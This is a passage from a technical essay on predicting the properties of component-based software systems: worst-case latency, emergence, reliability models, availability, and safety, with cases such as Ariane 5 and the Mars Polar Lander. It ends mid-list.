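If speed depends on the architecture, the usage, the hardware and several properties of each component, it does not belong in just one of the five classes. Crnkovic and colleagues treat scalability as directly composable and architecture-related, timeliness as architecture-related and derived, and responsiveness as directly composable, architecture-related and usage-dependent.

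This is better than a single label, but the class of each measure still depends on what the engineer holds constant. In the substation tests, the machine never changed and clock signals started the tasks at fixed intervals. The average delay therefore depended only on the components' execution times and how the team arranged the components, which made it architecture-related. An engineer who treats each task's priority and interval as properties of the components rather than of the architecture would call it derived. In a web shop, where the number of customers changes by the hour, the same measure is usage-dependent.

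Hardware has no obvious place in the scheme. An engineer can treat the processor as part of the environment, which would make every response time in milliseconds environment-dependent, or as part of the assembly, in which case the processor needs its own figure. Palladio in effect treats it as part of the assembly. Developers state how much processing a component needs, and the tools divide this by the speed of the machine. The amount of processing is much easier to reuse than a time because it stays the same when the buyer moves to a similar but faster processor. It still changes with the input, so a supplier who gives one figure also has to say which requests it covers.

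## Derived and emergent properties

A controller that opens a circuit breaker quickly on average may still occasionally exceed the 100 ms limit. To rule this out, an engineer has to calculate the worst-case latency, the longest possible time between when a task is due and when it finishes. Crnkovic and colleagues use this calculation to illustrate derived properties because it combines several different properties of the components.

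### Calculating the longest delay

Suppose that several tasks share one processor and that each has a fixed priority. When a more urgent task comes due, it interrupts a less urgent one. A task may also have to wait for a less urgent task that is using something only one task can use at a time, such as a shared record. Engineers call this wait blocking. The worst-case latency of a task is then

*L* = *C* + *B* + Σ⌈*L*/*T*ⱼ⌉ × *C*ⱼ,

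where *C* is the task's longest execution time and *B* is its longest blocking time. The sum covers every task *j* with a higher priority, which comes due every *T*ⱼ and runs for up to *C*ⱼ each time. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, so ⌈*L*/*T*ⱼ⌉ is the number of times that task *j* can come due before the less urgent task finishes.

*L* appears on both sides because a task that takes longer gives the others more chances to interrupt it, and each interruption makes it take longer. *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling* (Audsley, Burns and colleagues, 1993) solves the equation by iteration. The method starts with a trial value of zero, calculates the right-hand side, uses the result as the next trial value, and stops when the value no longer changes.

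Take a low-priority task that needs 4 ms, below one task that needs 3 ms every 10 ms and another that needs 5 ms every 20 ms. With no blocking, the calculation runs as follows:

| Trial value | Runs of the 3 ms task | Runs of the 5 ms task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 | 0 | 4 ms |
| 4 ms | 1 | 1 | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 ms |
| 12 ms | 2 | 1 | 4 + 6 + 5 = 15 ms |
| 15 ms | 2 | 1 | 4 + 6 + 5 = 15 ms |

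The worst-case latency is 15 ms. The two urgent tasks take up the first 8 ms. The low-priority task then runs for 2 ms, until the 3 ms task comes due again at 10 ms. The low-priority task resumes at 13 ms and finishes at 15 ms. This upper limit is exact, because the delay occurs if all three tasks come due together and take their full time.

The latency depends on each kind of input. If a fourth task with even lower priority can block the low-priority task for 2 ms, the latency rises to 17 ms. If the 3 ms task comes due only every 20 ms, the latency falls to 12 ms. If the 4 ms task had the highest priority and nothing could block it, it would always finish in 4 ms.

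The effects of such changes do not simply add up. In an example from Audsley and colleagues, three tasks need 1, 2 and 5 units of time, and the least urgent finishes after 8 units. If the most urgent task needs 2 more units, the least urgent finishes after 12 units rather than 10, because the middle task comes due every 9 units and now interrupts it a second time.

The equation also has to include the right inputs. Audsley and colleagues describe an urgent task that needs 3 units of time every 12, and a less urgent one that needs 6 units and has to finish within 10. The equation gives the less urgent task a latency of 9, which meets its deadline. But if the urgent task has to wait for a message that can arrive up to 4 units late, a late message followed by one on time can make two of its runs fall only 8 units apart. The less urgent task can then take 12 units and miss its deadline, although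 the equation still gives 9. Audsley and colleagues therefore add the possible lateness to the equation as another input.

### What "emergent" can mean

Crnkovic and Larsson's July 2004 slides call this class "derived (emerging) properties". The 2005 chapter uses the two words inconsistently. It describes emerging properties as an especially interesting part of the derived class, those that matter for the assembly but are not visible in the components. Later it writes "derived (emerging)" again, as if the words were synonyms.

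Someone who calls a property emergent may be making any of three claims:

- Engineers calculate it from different properties of the parts.
- It is not defined for a part on its own.
- Nobody could predict it from the parts, even in principle.

These claims are independent enough to cause confusion. Battery life is a derived property because an engineer calculates it from capacity and power draw, but each module with a battery also has its own battery life. A loop of connections between components cannot exist in a single component, but an engineer can find it on the wiring diagram without measuring any property of the components.

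According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, the philosopher C. D. Broad argued in 1925 that no one could deduce certain properties of a whole, even from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation and in other wholes. He also held that the parts and their arrangement completely determine those properties. Someone who had observed one such whole could therefore expect the same properties in an identical one, but could not have deduced them before observing the first.

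Worst-case latency is clearly a derived property and clearly fails Broad's test. An engineer can measure each execution time separately, look up the periods and priorities, and calculate the latency of a combination that nobody has built. Latency is also defined for a single task. The low-priority task would have a latency of 4 ms if it had the processor to itself.

An engineer might still say that latency "cannot be predicted from the components", meaning that it cannot be predicted from a task's own execution time alone, or from the tasks' execution times without their priorities. Both statements are true, but they are much weaker than Broad's claim, which applies even to someone who knows how the parts are arranged. For engineering purposes, it is more useful to call a property emergent if the whole has it and it is not defined for individual components, whether or not anyone can predict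 it.

### Properties that only a simulation reveals

Some properties may be predictable in principle even though no equation gives the answer. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a property weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules governing the parts, their starting state and any outside influences, but only by simulation. A simulation works out what the parts do one step at a time, so predicting further ahead takes more work.

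Bedau's simplest example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three of its neighbours were. A square of four living cells never changes. Anyone can deduce this from the rules, because each living cell has three living neighbours and no dead cell has more than two.

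The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, is far harder to predict. It grows irregularly and produces gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

Worst-case latency is not weakly emergent, because an engineer can calculate it with the equation instead of simulating the processor step by step. The trial values of 4 and 12 ms do not describe the state of the processor at those times. After 4 ms, for example, the low-priority task has not started.

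If an upper limit is enough, an engineer does not need iteration either. Davis and Burns (2008), in *Response Time Upper Bounds for Fixed Priority Real-Time Systems*, derive limits that an engineer can calculate directly from a formula. A crude limit of this kind is easy to find. Rounding up adds less than one run of each urgent task, so in the three-task example

*L* < (4 + 3 + 5)/(1 − 3/10 − 5/20) ≈ 26.7 ms.

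This is well above the true value of 15 ms, but it would be enough to show that the task meets a 30 ms deadline.

Under Bedau's definition, a property is weakly emergent only if no shortcut can replace simulating the system. Larsson and his colleagues predicted average delays in the substation software by simulating one full cycle of the schedule, after which it repeats. But an engineer can work out the averages by hand for their two-task assembly, so using a simulation does not make those averages weakly emergent.

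The main objection to weak emergence is that it describes the limits of our knowledge, not a feature of the world. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes this objection to Wilson (2013), among others. Bedau's paper replies that weak emergence depends on whether a shorter derivation exists, not on whether anyone has found it. If none exists, even a being that could calculate at enormous speed would have to go through the steps.

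This answers the objection to the definition, but the definition is still difficult to apply. Bedau knows of no proof that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut, but argues that the claim has good empirical support. An engineer who calls a property weakly emergent usually knows only that nobody has found a shortcut, and a better theory could show that the label was wrong.

A more general limit has been proved. Patterns in the Game of Life can act as a general-purpose computer, so no single procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. For the same reason, no procedure can determine for every program whether it will finish. The latency equation avoids this problem by assuming that each task has a known maximum execution time. Engineers can make that assumption true by restricting the code, for example by limiting how many times a loop may repeat.

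Properties known only from simulation can still show regularities. For example, someone could run many random starting patterns in the Game of Life, record what share soon produce a glider, and use that share to estimate the chance that the next random pattern will.

Bedau also describes Norman Packard's simulation of evolving organisms, in which mutation rates could themselves evolve. These rates tended to fall to between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The researchers thought this range balanced keeping useful behaviour against trying new behaviour. If so, destroying that useful behaviour should make higher rates useful again. When the researchers scrambled all the genes that controlled behaviour, the average mutation rate rose sharply and later fell back. They had predicted that the rate would rise from a theory about the whole population, without deriving it from the individual organisms.

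### A deadline, a traffic jam and a deadlock

Crnkovic and colleagues define an end-to-end deadline as the longest time that can pass from when an assembly's first component starts until its last one finishes. In their usage it is an exhibited property, although engineers more often use "deadline" for a required one. Suppose that the 3 ms task from the earlier example leaves a message, and that the 5 ms task collects any waiting messages each time it comes due. The 3 ms task has the higher priority, so the two tasks have worst-case latencies of 3 and 8 ms. A message that just misses one collection waits up to 20 ms for the next, so the whole process takes at most

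3 + 20 + 8 = 31 ms.

This property is derived, since it depends on execution times, periods and priorities. It is also emergent in the engineering sense, because it is an interval from one component to another, which neither component has alone. But it is not weakly emergent, let alone unpredictable in principle, because an engineer can find the limit by adding three numbers.

A traffic jam is likewise derived and emergent. It depends on the cars' speeds, the gaps between them and the drivers' reaction times, and a single car cannot be a jam. Whether it is weakly emergent depends on what one wants to know. If 2,000 cars an hour arrive at roadworks that let through 1,800, the queue grows by 200 cars an hour, which can be worked out without a simulation. Predicting whether one driver's sudden braking will stop the traffic half a kilometre behind may well require simulating the individual cars.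 Bedau's definition allows for this difference because it applies to a particular state of a particular system, not to traffic jams in general.

Deadlock is also emergent. It occurs when two components wait forever because each has locked a file that the other needs. An engineer can still tell that it is possible by checking the order in which each component locks the files.

### Whether testing components is useless

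Although people often call safety emergent, a safety engineer would need to show that it is unpredictable in Broad's sense before concluding that component tests can't help to establish it. If a property is derived, component tests supply the inputs to the calculation. If it is not defined for a single component, engineers can still measure the component properties that produce it. Even if it is weakly emergent, simulating it requires accurate information about how each component behaves.

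Broad's sense is also the hardest to apply to software. A computer carries out a program's instructions one at a time, so someone with the code, the inputs and a description of the hardware could at least simulate the program. Buyers of closed components usually lack some of this information, but that doesn't make the software's behavior unpredictable in principle.

Component tests may also fail to predict the behaviour of the whole for more ordinary reasons. Engineers may not know which properties to measure, a problem that Crnkovic and colleagues call the major challenge with emerging properties. The tests also cannot reveal what the assembly's designers decide later, such as a task's priority.

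Small measurement errors can also matter. In the three-task example, if the low-priority task needs 9 ms instead of 4, its worst-case latency is 20 ms. If it needs 10 ms, it is still running when both urgent tasks come due again at 20 ms, and its latency jumps to 29 ms. An engineer with a 25 ms deadline would therefore need to know the execution time to within less than a millisecond or leave a larger margin.

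## Reliability: when usage decides the value

Reliability depends on how often each situation occurs, whereas a task's worst-case latency is the same whether the worst case occurs every minute or once a year. *Evaluating Dependability Attributes of Component-Based Specifications* (Crnkovic and Grunske, 2007) defines reliability as the probability that a system will perform its intended function for a specified period under stated conditions. Those conditions include how people use the system. If a word processor crashes only when someone prints a table, a novelist may never see it fail, while an accountant may find it useless.

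Reliability is therefore a usage-dependent property, and Crnkovic and colleagues point out two difficulties with predicting such properties. A component's developers have to predict how people will use it in systems that may not exist yet. And an engineer who knows the whole system's usage profile still has to translate it into a profile for each component, which is hard if the system's configuration isn't settled.

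A mechanical part's reliability holds for any use within a stated tolerance, which makes its maker's task easier than a software maker's. Hamlet, Mason and Woit (2001) describe the dilemma for software: a maker who cannot know how buyers will use a component cannot certify it for every use, but if each buyer has to certify it again, buying ready-made components loses much of its appeal.

### Reusing old measurements

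Sometimes a buyer can reuse the maker's measurements. If the new usage lies entirely within the old, the property's value under the new usage cannot fall below the old minimum or rise above the old maximum:

*P*ₘᵢₙ(old) ≤ *P*(new) ≤ *P*ₘₐₓ(old).

A buyer whose requirement the old minimum already meets does not need to measure again. The old average, however, does not carry over. Suppose that a component converts documents, and that its maker measured the reliability for four kinds of document:

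| Kind of document | Reliability | Share in old usage | Share in new usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 0.999 | 50% | 0% |
| Long text | 0.99 | 30% | 50% |
| Tables | 0.97 | 15% | 50% |
| Scanned pages | 0.90 | 5% | 0% |
| Average | | 0.987 | 0.980 |

The new users never send scanned pages, which cause the most trouble, yet they see 20 failures per 1,000 documents, up from 13 for the old users. The old minimum of 0.90 is still a valid lower limit, which is enough for a buyer who needs 0.90. It doesn't show whether the software reaches 0.985, and a buyer who needs that level would be wrong to rely on the old average. The same caution applies to any average over a mix of requests, including a language model's refusal rate.

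The rule also works only for fairly broad kinds of input. A program that behaves the same way every time either converts a particular document or fails on it, so its reliability for that document is 1 or 0. If the maker listed every document separately, the old minimum would be 0 and the old maximum 1, and the rule would exclude nothing. Grouping documents into kinds gives more useful limits, but then the buyer must assume that the new users' tables resemble those in the maker's tests.

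### Which components run

If the old measurements do not cover the new usage, an engineer has to calculate the reliability. Crnkovic and Grunske outline four steps: start from a usage profile, work out how likely each component is to run, measure the reliability of each component, and combine the results. Roger Cheung described an early method of this kind in *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model* (1980).

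Cheung used a Markov model, in which a process moves between states and the chance of each move depends only on the current state. Each component is a state, and two end states represent success and failure. A run starts in the first component. Component *i* works correctly with probability *R*ᵢ, and otherwise the run ends in failure. If it works, it passes control to component *j* with probability *P*ᵢⱼ or ends the run in success with probability *E*ᵢ. The engineer measures *P*ᵢⱼ and *E*ᵢ by observing how the program runs for a particular group of users, so they represent that group's usage profile.

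If *r*ᵢ is the probability that a run now entering component *i* will end in success, then

*r*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ × (*E*ᵢ + Σ*P*ᵢⱼ*r*ⱼ).

There is one such equation for each component. Solving them together gives *r*₁, the reliability of the whole system for one run.

Suppose that component 1 has a reliability of 0.999 and passes control either to component 2, with 0.99, or to component 3, with 0.95. Both then finish the run. If 80 per cent of runs go to component 2, the system's reliability is

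0.999 × (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.981.

If only 20 per cent do, it is

0.999 × (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.957.

Failures rise from 19 to 43 per 1,000 runs, although no component or connection has changed. If failures in successive runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in 50 runs falls from about 38 to 11 per cent.

The equations can also handle loops. Suppose 80 per cent of runs go to component 2, but half the time component 2 passes control back to component 1 instead of finishing. The system's reliability falls from 0.981 to about 0.969, because components 1 and 2 now often run more than once.

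When failures are rare, there is a simpler way to get nearly the same answer. The engineer multiplies each component's chance of failure by the average number of times it runs, and adds the results. In the example with the loop, components 1, 2 and 3 run on average 1.67, 1.33 and 0.33 times, so the chance of failure is about

1.67 × 0.001 + 1.33 × 0.01 + 0.33 × 0.05 ≈ 0.032.

This gives a reliability of 0.968. For reliable components, then, what matters about usage is mainly how often each component runs.

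Cheung also used the model to find the components whose reliability matters most, which can help a team decide where to concentrate its testing. In the version without the loop, the answer depends on the users:

| Change | System reliability if 80% of runs go to component 2 | System reliability if 20% do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.981 | 0.957 |
| Halve component 2's failure rate | 0.985 | 0.958 |
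| Halve component 3's failure rate | 0.986 | 0.977 |

For the first group of users, improving component 2 prevents about as many failures as improving component 3. For the second group, improving component 3 prevents twenty times as many failures as improving component 2.

### What each component receives

Cheung's example changes how often each component runs but keeps each component's reliability constant. Usage can also change a component's reliability, because the component may handle some inputs better than others. The theory by Hamlet, Mason and Woit deals with this effect, and their earlier workshop paper, *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, works through the calculation.

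The maker divides a component's possible inputs into groups, called subdomains, and tests each group with random inputs to estimate its failure rate. The maker then publishes these rates on a data sheet, like the sheets that come with electrical parts, without having to know how often buyers will use each group. If a fraction *h*ᵢ of a buyer's inputs falls in group *i*, which has failure rate *f*ᵢ, the component's reliability for that buyer is

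*R* = Σ*h*ᵢ(1 − *f*ᵢ).

The buyer still has to find what fraction of inputs falls in each group for components that receive their inputs from other components. To do this, the buyer takes random inputs from each of the first component's groups, runs the component on them, and counts how many outputs fall in each of the next component's groups.

In the workshop paper's example, component A takes a whole number, subtracts 13, drops any minus sign and passes the square root to component B. A's failure rate is 1 per cent for negative numbers, zero for the number 0 and 0.1 per cent for positive numbers. These groups make up 30, 10 and 60 per cent of the inputs. A's reliability is therefore

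0.3 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.999 = 0.9964.

B has a failure rate of 2 per cent for numbers above 100 and 10 per cent for zero and below, and a rate of zero in between. Running A on 1,000 samples from each of its two large groups shows how often it produces a number above 100:

| A's input | Share of inputs | Share of outputs above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 30% | 85.0% |
| Zero | 10% | 0% |
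| Positive | 60% | 83.6% |

About 76 per cent of B's inputs are therefore above 100, and none of the samples falls in B's worst group. B's reliability is about 0.985 and that of the pair is 0.9964 × 0.985 ≈ 0.981. (The paper prints 0.883, because its calculation uses a failure rate of 1 for the number 0 instead of the stated rate of 0.)

Suppose another buyer's inputs are 90 per cent zeros, with the rest split equally between negative and positive numbers. Only about 8 per cent of B's inputs are then above 100, and the pair's reliability rises to 0.998, or 2 failures per 1,000 runs compared with the first buyer's 19. The difference comes entirely from the inputs, because both buyers run the same two components in the same order every time and Cheung's transition probabilities would be identical for them.

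The data sheet solves the maker's problem only if the failure rate within each group stays the same for every buyer. Hamlet and colleagues assume that all inputs within a group are equally likely, because users can rarely say anything more precise. But they warn that the profile a component receives inside a system can be very "spikey", or concentrated on a few inputs. If a component fails on 10 of the 10,000 inputs in a group, its data sheet will give a failure rate of about 0.1 per cent. A buyer whose system sends one of those ten inputs half the time will see a failure rate of at least 50 per cent. Smaller groups reduce this risk, but the maker then has more groups to test.

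The buyer also has considerable work to do. Hamlet and colleagues acknowledge that a tool for translating profiles would do almost all the work of running a small random test on the proposed system, leaving out only the code that connects the components. The buyer mainly avoids having to check whether each output is correct, since the failure rates come from the data sheets. That is valuable if checking is slow or expensive. Otherwise, the buyer might as well connect the components and test the system, although a small test would not reveal rare failures.

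### Do the assumptions hold?

Both methods multiply reliabilities, which assumes that components fail independently. This assumption often matters less than one might expect when all the components have to work. Suppose that every run passes through two components and that each fails in 1 per cent of runs. The system's reliability is 0.9801 if the failures are independent, and it can only range from 0.98, if the components never fail in the same run, to 0.99, if they always do.

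Independence matters far more when engineers use spare components to improve reliability. If two components do the same job, each fails in 1 of 100 runs, and the system fails only when both fail, then independent failures give a system failure rate of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If both fail in the same runs, the rate is 1 in 100, and the second component adds no reliability. A 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Hamlet and colleagues call coincident failure the most important unsolved problem in high-reliability computing.

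A wrong output can also create dependence between components in a chain. When the buyer runs a faulty A to learn what B will receive, the wrong outputs distort B's calculated profile. Hamlet and colleagues found ways to make such errors conservative, but regarded the work as preliminary.

Successive runs may also depend on each other. Someone whose document has just made a program fail is likely to try the same document again, so failures tend to cluster. Clustering need not change the average number of failures, but it means that more users will get through 50 runs without one, and the rest will often see several.

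Cheung's model also assumes that which component runs next does not depend on how the run reached the current one. Real users often violate this assumption. For example, a shopper who has just paid is more likely to log out than one who is still browsing, even if both are looking at the same page. For reliable components, the resulting error is usually small, because the average number of times each component runs matters more than the order. A component with a reliability of 0.99 has a 0.904 chance of no failure if it runs exactly ten times, and a 0.908 chance if it runs ten times on average with the variation that a Markov model implies.

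An engineer could remove the error by adding states that record the history, but models of complex systems quickly become very large. Crnkovic and Grunske describe a remedy that Claes Wohlin and Per Runeson proposed in 1994, which arranges the usage model in levels, from types of user down to individual services. If 70 per cent of a shop's activity comes from customers, and 40 per cent of customer activity is searching, customer searches make up 28 per cent of the total. If the proportion of customers changes, the engineer can update one number without changing the description of customers' behaviour.

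A change in usage over time is more serious. If an engineer measures the transition probabilities for Cheung's model when 80 per cent of runs go to component 2, the model will still predict 19 failures per 1,000 runs after users' habits change and the true number rises to 43. Better mathematics cannot prevent this, so someone has to keep measuring usage after the system is in service.

The connections can also fail. *Software Reliability Model for Modular Program Structure* (Littlewood, 1979) gives the transfers of control between components their own failure rates. If the transfer from component 1 in Cheung's example succeeds in only 99.5 per cent of runs, the system's reliability falls from 0.981 to 0.976. It is not safe to assume perfect connections, since the Aesop team traced most of its trouble to mismatches between parts that seemed to work well separately.

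The hardest requirement to meet may be knowing how reliable each component is. To show with 99 per cent confidence that a component fails less than once in 10,000 uses, its maker must run about 46,000 random tests in a row without a failure. If the data sheet divides the inputs into several groups, each group needs its own tests. A person or program also has to check every output.

How much an uncertain reliability figure matters depends on usage. If component 3's reliability is between 0.92 and 0.98, the system's reliability is between 0.975 and 0.987 when 20 per cent of runs use that component, and between 0.933 and 0.981 when 80 per cent do. Mason (2002), one of the originators of the data-sheet theory, describes his approach as making it "possible, if not currently plausible" to combine component reliabilities accurately and safely.

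### Tests on real software

*Theory of System Reliability Based on Components* reports only a preliminary experiment on grep, a text-search program, and calls the results promising. Researchers have more thoroughly tested models closer to Cheung's. In *Comparison of architecture-based software reliability models*, they put the real faults that developers had found during integration testing and use back into a C program of almost 10,000 lines. They then ran randomly generated test cases and checked the results against the corrected program. The models' predictions were within about 3 per cent of the measured reliability.

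When software rarely fails, a small error in predicted reliability can mean a large error in the predicted number of failures. If a system's true reliability is 0.99, a prediction of 0.96 is about 3 per cent too low, yet it implies four times as many failures. An engineer who wants to know how many failures to expect should compare predicted and measured failure rates instead of reliabilities.

A component's reliability may also depend on the outside services it calls. Hamlet and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only components that make no outside calls. *Reliability prediction for component-based software architectures* (Reussner, Schmidt and Poernomo, 2003) instead treats reliability as a function of both the usage profile and the reliability of those services. If a component's own code has a reliability of 0.999 and it calls a payment service twice, its reliability is 0.999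 × *s*², where *s* is the reliability of the service. This gives 0.997 if *s* is 0.999, but only 0.959 if *s* is 0.98. Reussner and colleagues' measurements on an e-commerce example supported their predictions. A later approach, KIT's *Reliability Prediction for Component-based Software Architectures*, calculates the chance that a user completes a particular scenario without a failure. Architects can use it to compare designs before the components are finished.

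*Large Empirical Case Study of Architecture-Based Software Reliability* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hamill and Perugupalli, 2005) reports a much larger test, on the GCC compiler, which translates programs into machine code. *Empirical assessment of architecture-based reliability of open-source software* (Perugupalli, 2004) describes the method. Perugupalli ran test cases on a version of the compiler that recorded which parts of the code each test used, and built a usage profile from these records. He then traced the failed tests back to faults in the source code to find how often each component had failed, and used the results to estimate the reliability of the whole compiler.

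This procedure checks whether the model can reconstruct a system's reliability from its parts. It is a weaker test of whether a buyer could have predicted that reliability, because the component figures came from failures of the finished compiler, not from suppliers' separate tests of each part. The usage profile also came from test cases, which may exercise unusual features far more often than ordinary programmers do.

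The same research group traced failures in large open-source programs and found that a significant number came from faults in more than one component. This violates the models' assumption that each failure belongs to a single component. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 runs fail because of a fault that spans two components. An engineer who counts these failures against both will give each a reliability of 0.99 and predict about 20 failures instead of 10. Counting them against only one component would give the correct total, but the engineer might then expect that replacing that component will solve the problem, when it might not.

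In *A Large-Scale Industrial Case Study on Architecture-based Software Reliability Analysis* (2010), Koziolek, Schlich and Bilich applied Cheung's model to an ABB industrial control system with more than three million lines of code. The system had more than 100 components in nine subsystems, which they used as the model's states. They estimated each subsystem's failure rate with a statistical model of how reliability changes as developers fix faults, and took the transition probabilities from the system's logs. They then calculated how sensitive the system's reliability was to each subsystem.

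The ABB study shows that engineers can apply Cheung's model to a very large system if they treat whole subsystems as components. It is better evidence for using the model to decide where to improve a system than for trusting its exact predictions, because errors in the estimates can make the predictions wrong without changing how the subsystems rank. For example, if every estimated failure rate is twice the true one, the model will predict about twice as many failures as it should, but the order of the subsystems will stay the same.

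### Architecture, usage and repair

Crnkovic and colleagues place reliability in both the architecture-related and the usage-dependent classes. The architecture determines which paths a run can take, and usage determines how often runs take each one. If every run had to pass through all three of Cheung's components, the system's reliability would be 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.940, regardless of usage. If each run instead uses either component 2 or component 3, the reliability can be anywhere from 0.949 to 0.989, depending on the share of runs that use each. Without the usage profile, an engineer could calculate this range but not the value within it.

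Availability, or readiness when needed, also depends on how long repairs take. *Software Reliability Theory* explains that an engineer can calculate it from the mean time to failure and the mean time to repair:

availability = time to failure/(time to failure + time to repair).

A server that crashes once an hour and restarts in one second is available more than 99.9 per cent of the time. It would still be a poor choice for a calculation that takes three hours and has to start again after every crash.

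An engineer cannot always calculate an assembly's availability from the availability figures that suppliers publish for its components. Suppose an assembly needs two components, each of which runs for an average of 1,000 hours between failures and takes 1 hour to repair. Each is available 99.9 per cent of the time, and multiplying the two figures gives 99.8 per cent. But the assembly fails about every 500 hours, and if operators must spend another 9 hours reinstalling and testing all of it after each repair, it stays down for 10 hours each time. Its availability is then 500/510, or about 98 per cent, and its downtime is roughly ten times the amount calculated by multiplying.

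According to Crnkovic and colleagues, availability does not compose in the way that reliability does, partly because it also depends on repair time. The engineer needs the repair time for the integrated system as well as for each component, and both depend on maintenance and support. A supplier can measure how long it takes to replace a faulty component on a test bench, but not how long a customer will wait for a technician.

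## Safety: when the surroundings decide the value

Safety depends on even more of the world outside the software than availability does, including who is nearby. Crnkovic and colleagues use safety as their example of an environment-dependent property, because even an engineer who knows the complete usage profile cannot calculate a system's safety without knowing its surroundings.

The usage profile covers only the requests a system receives, while the environment determines the effects of the system's behaviour. Suppose a warehouse and a hospital each use the same model of delivery robot for the same 500 trips a day. In both places, the robot strays from its path once in 10,000 trips, or once every 20 days. Someone is within its reach 0.1 per cent of the time in the warehouse and 20 per cent of the time in the hospital. The robot will hit someone about once in 55 years in the warehouse and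 once every 100 days in the hospital, although its usage and reliability are the same in both.

The calculation is easy with figures for both the robot and the building, but the robot's maker has only the first. Crnkovic and colleagues concede that one could therefore place such properties outside the scope of prediction from components, but add that engineers can usually assume an environment or even require one. If the maker sold the robot only for buildings where people are within reach at most 1 per cent of the time, it could promise an average of at most one collision every 2,000 days.

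Usage and environment can overlap. If the robot has a camera and stops for people, a crowded corridor changes its inputs as well as the consequences of its mistakes.

Crnkovic and colleagues classify safety as derived, usage-dependent and environment-dependent, but not as architecture-related. This seems to be an oversight, since elsewhere they list architecture among the things that produce safety. For example, whether a wrong calculation reaches the robot's motors depends on which components are between the two.

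### Whether a component can be safe

Crnkovic and colleagues call safety "a system attribute, neither a component nor an assembly attribute". An assembly, in their terms, leaves out the environment. The argument for their claim has three premises:

1. Safety concerns harm in the world.
2. Whether a given behaviour causes harm depends on the surroundings.
3. A component has no fixed surroundings, because buyers can put it into different systems.

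It follows that no component is safe or unsafe by itself. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives two examples in *Engineering a Safer World*. A gun fired in an empty desert may be safe and reliable, while the same gun fired in a crowded shopping mall is just as reliable but not safe. Similarly, nobody can tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining one of its valves.

The second premise holds better for some hazards than for others. Replacing a toxic coolant with water removes the danger of coolant poisoning in any plant, though water may introduce other dangers.

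The third premise needs more care, because a similar argument would show that no component is reliable by itself. Reliability also depends on conditions, and Leveson acknowledges that heat or magnetic interference can affect it. Engineers deal with this by stating the conditions. She points out that if a driver brakes too late to avoid a collision, nobody says the brakes failed, because their designers never intended them to stop a car in that distance.

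Even if safety is undefined for a component on its own, it can be defined for a component in a particular kind of surroundings, as reliability can. In practice, the engineer has to specify more for safety. A statement of reliability might need a temperature range and a usage profile, while a statement of safety might also have to cover the other components, the physical equipment and the people nearby.

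### The first flight of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to software that had worked on an earlier rocket, Ariane 4.

The software ran in two identical inertial reference systems, units that measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One part aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers let this part run for about 40 seconds into the flight, so that a countdown halted at the last moment could resume without a realignment of 45 minutes or more. Launch teams had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

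The alignment software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number stayed safely below the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit about 37 seconds after the main engine ignited. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

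The case supports the third premise, since the same code was harmless in one rocket and disastrous in another. It also shows that the boundary between usage and environment depends on which system is being considered. An engineer considering only the inertial unit would call the new flight path a change in usage, because the unit received larger input values, but the requests made of the rocket as a whole had not changed.

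Testing components can still be useful. Lions and his colleagues found that a ground test of the unit alone, using a turntable and simulated signals for Ariane 5's flight path, would have exposed the fault. The supplier had tested the unit rigorously for other conditions, some harsher than Ariane 5 would produce. But the project's partners had agreed to leave the new flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested for it. In simulations of the complete flight, engineers replaced the real units with software models, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified.

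### Accidents in which nothing fails

Leveson argues that an accident can happen even when every component does exactly what its specification requires. The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, unfolded its landing legs during descent, which produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. Following its requirements, the software treated these signals as a sign of landing, so it shut down the engines and the spacecraft crashed. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, to distinguish it from accidents that start with a broken part.

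The specification arguably did fail. Leveson accepts that the designers made a mistake, but more testing of the legs and the software against their requirements would not have revealed it, because both would have passed. Ariane 5 was similar in that the inertial unit's specification required its processor to stop after any such error, and it did.

If accidents can happen without failures, making components more reliable does not necessarily make a system safer. In *Quality Attribute Support in a Component Technology for Vehicular Software*, Åkerholm, Fredriksson and colleagues apply the classification to vehicles and agree that nobody can identify safety at the level of a component. But they also write that reliability and safety do not conflict, because a reliable system does what its designers intended and nothing else. Leveson's counterexample is a pressure tank. Strengthening it makes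 it burst less often, but at a higher pressure. If the stronger tank bursts a tenth as often and each burst does twenty times the damage, the expected damage doubles. Reliability often helps safety, but an engineer has to check that it does in the system at hand.

Leveson's remedy is to start from the harm and work down to the parts. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out the four steps of her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Engineers first define the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary between the system and its environment. They then draw a diagram of what controls what. For each command, they ask whether a hazard could arise because a controller

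- does not give it,
- gives it,
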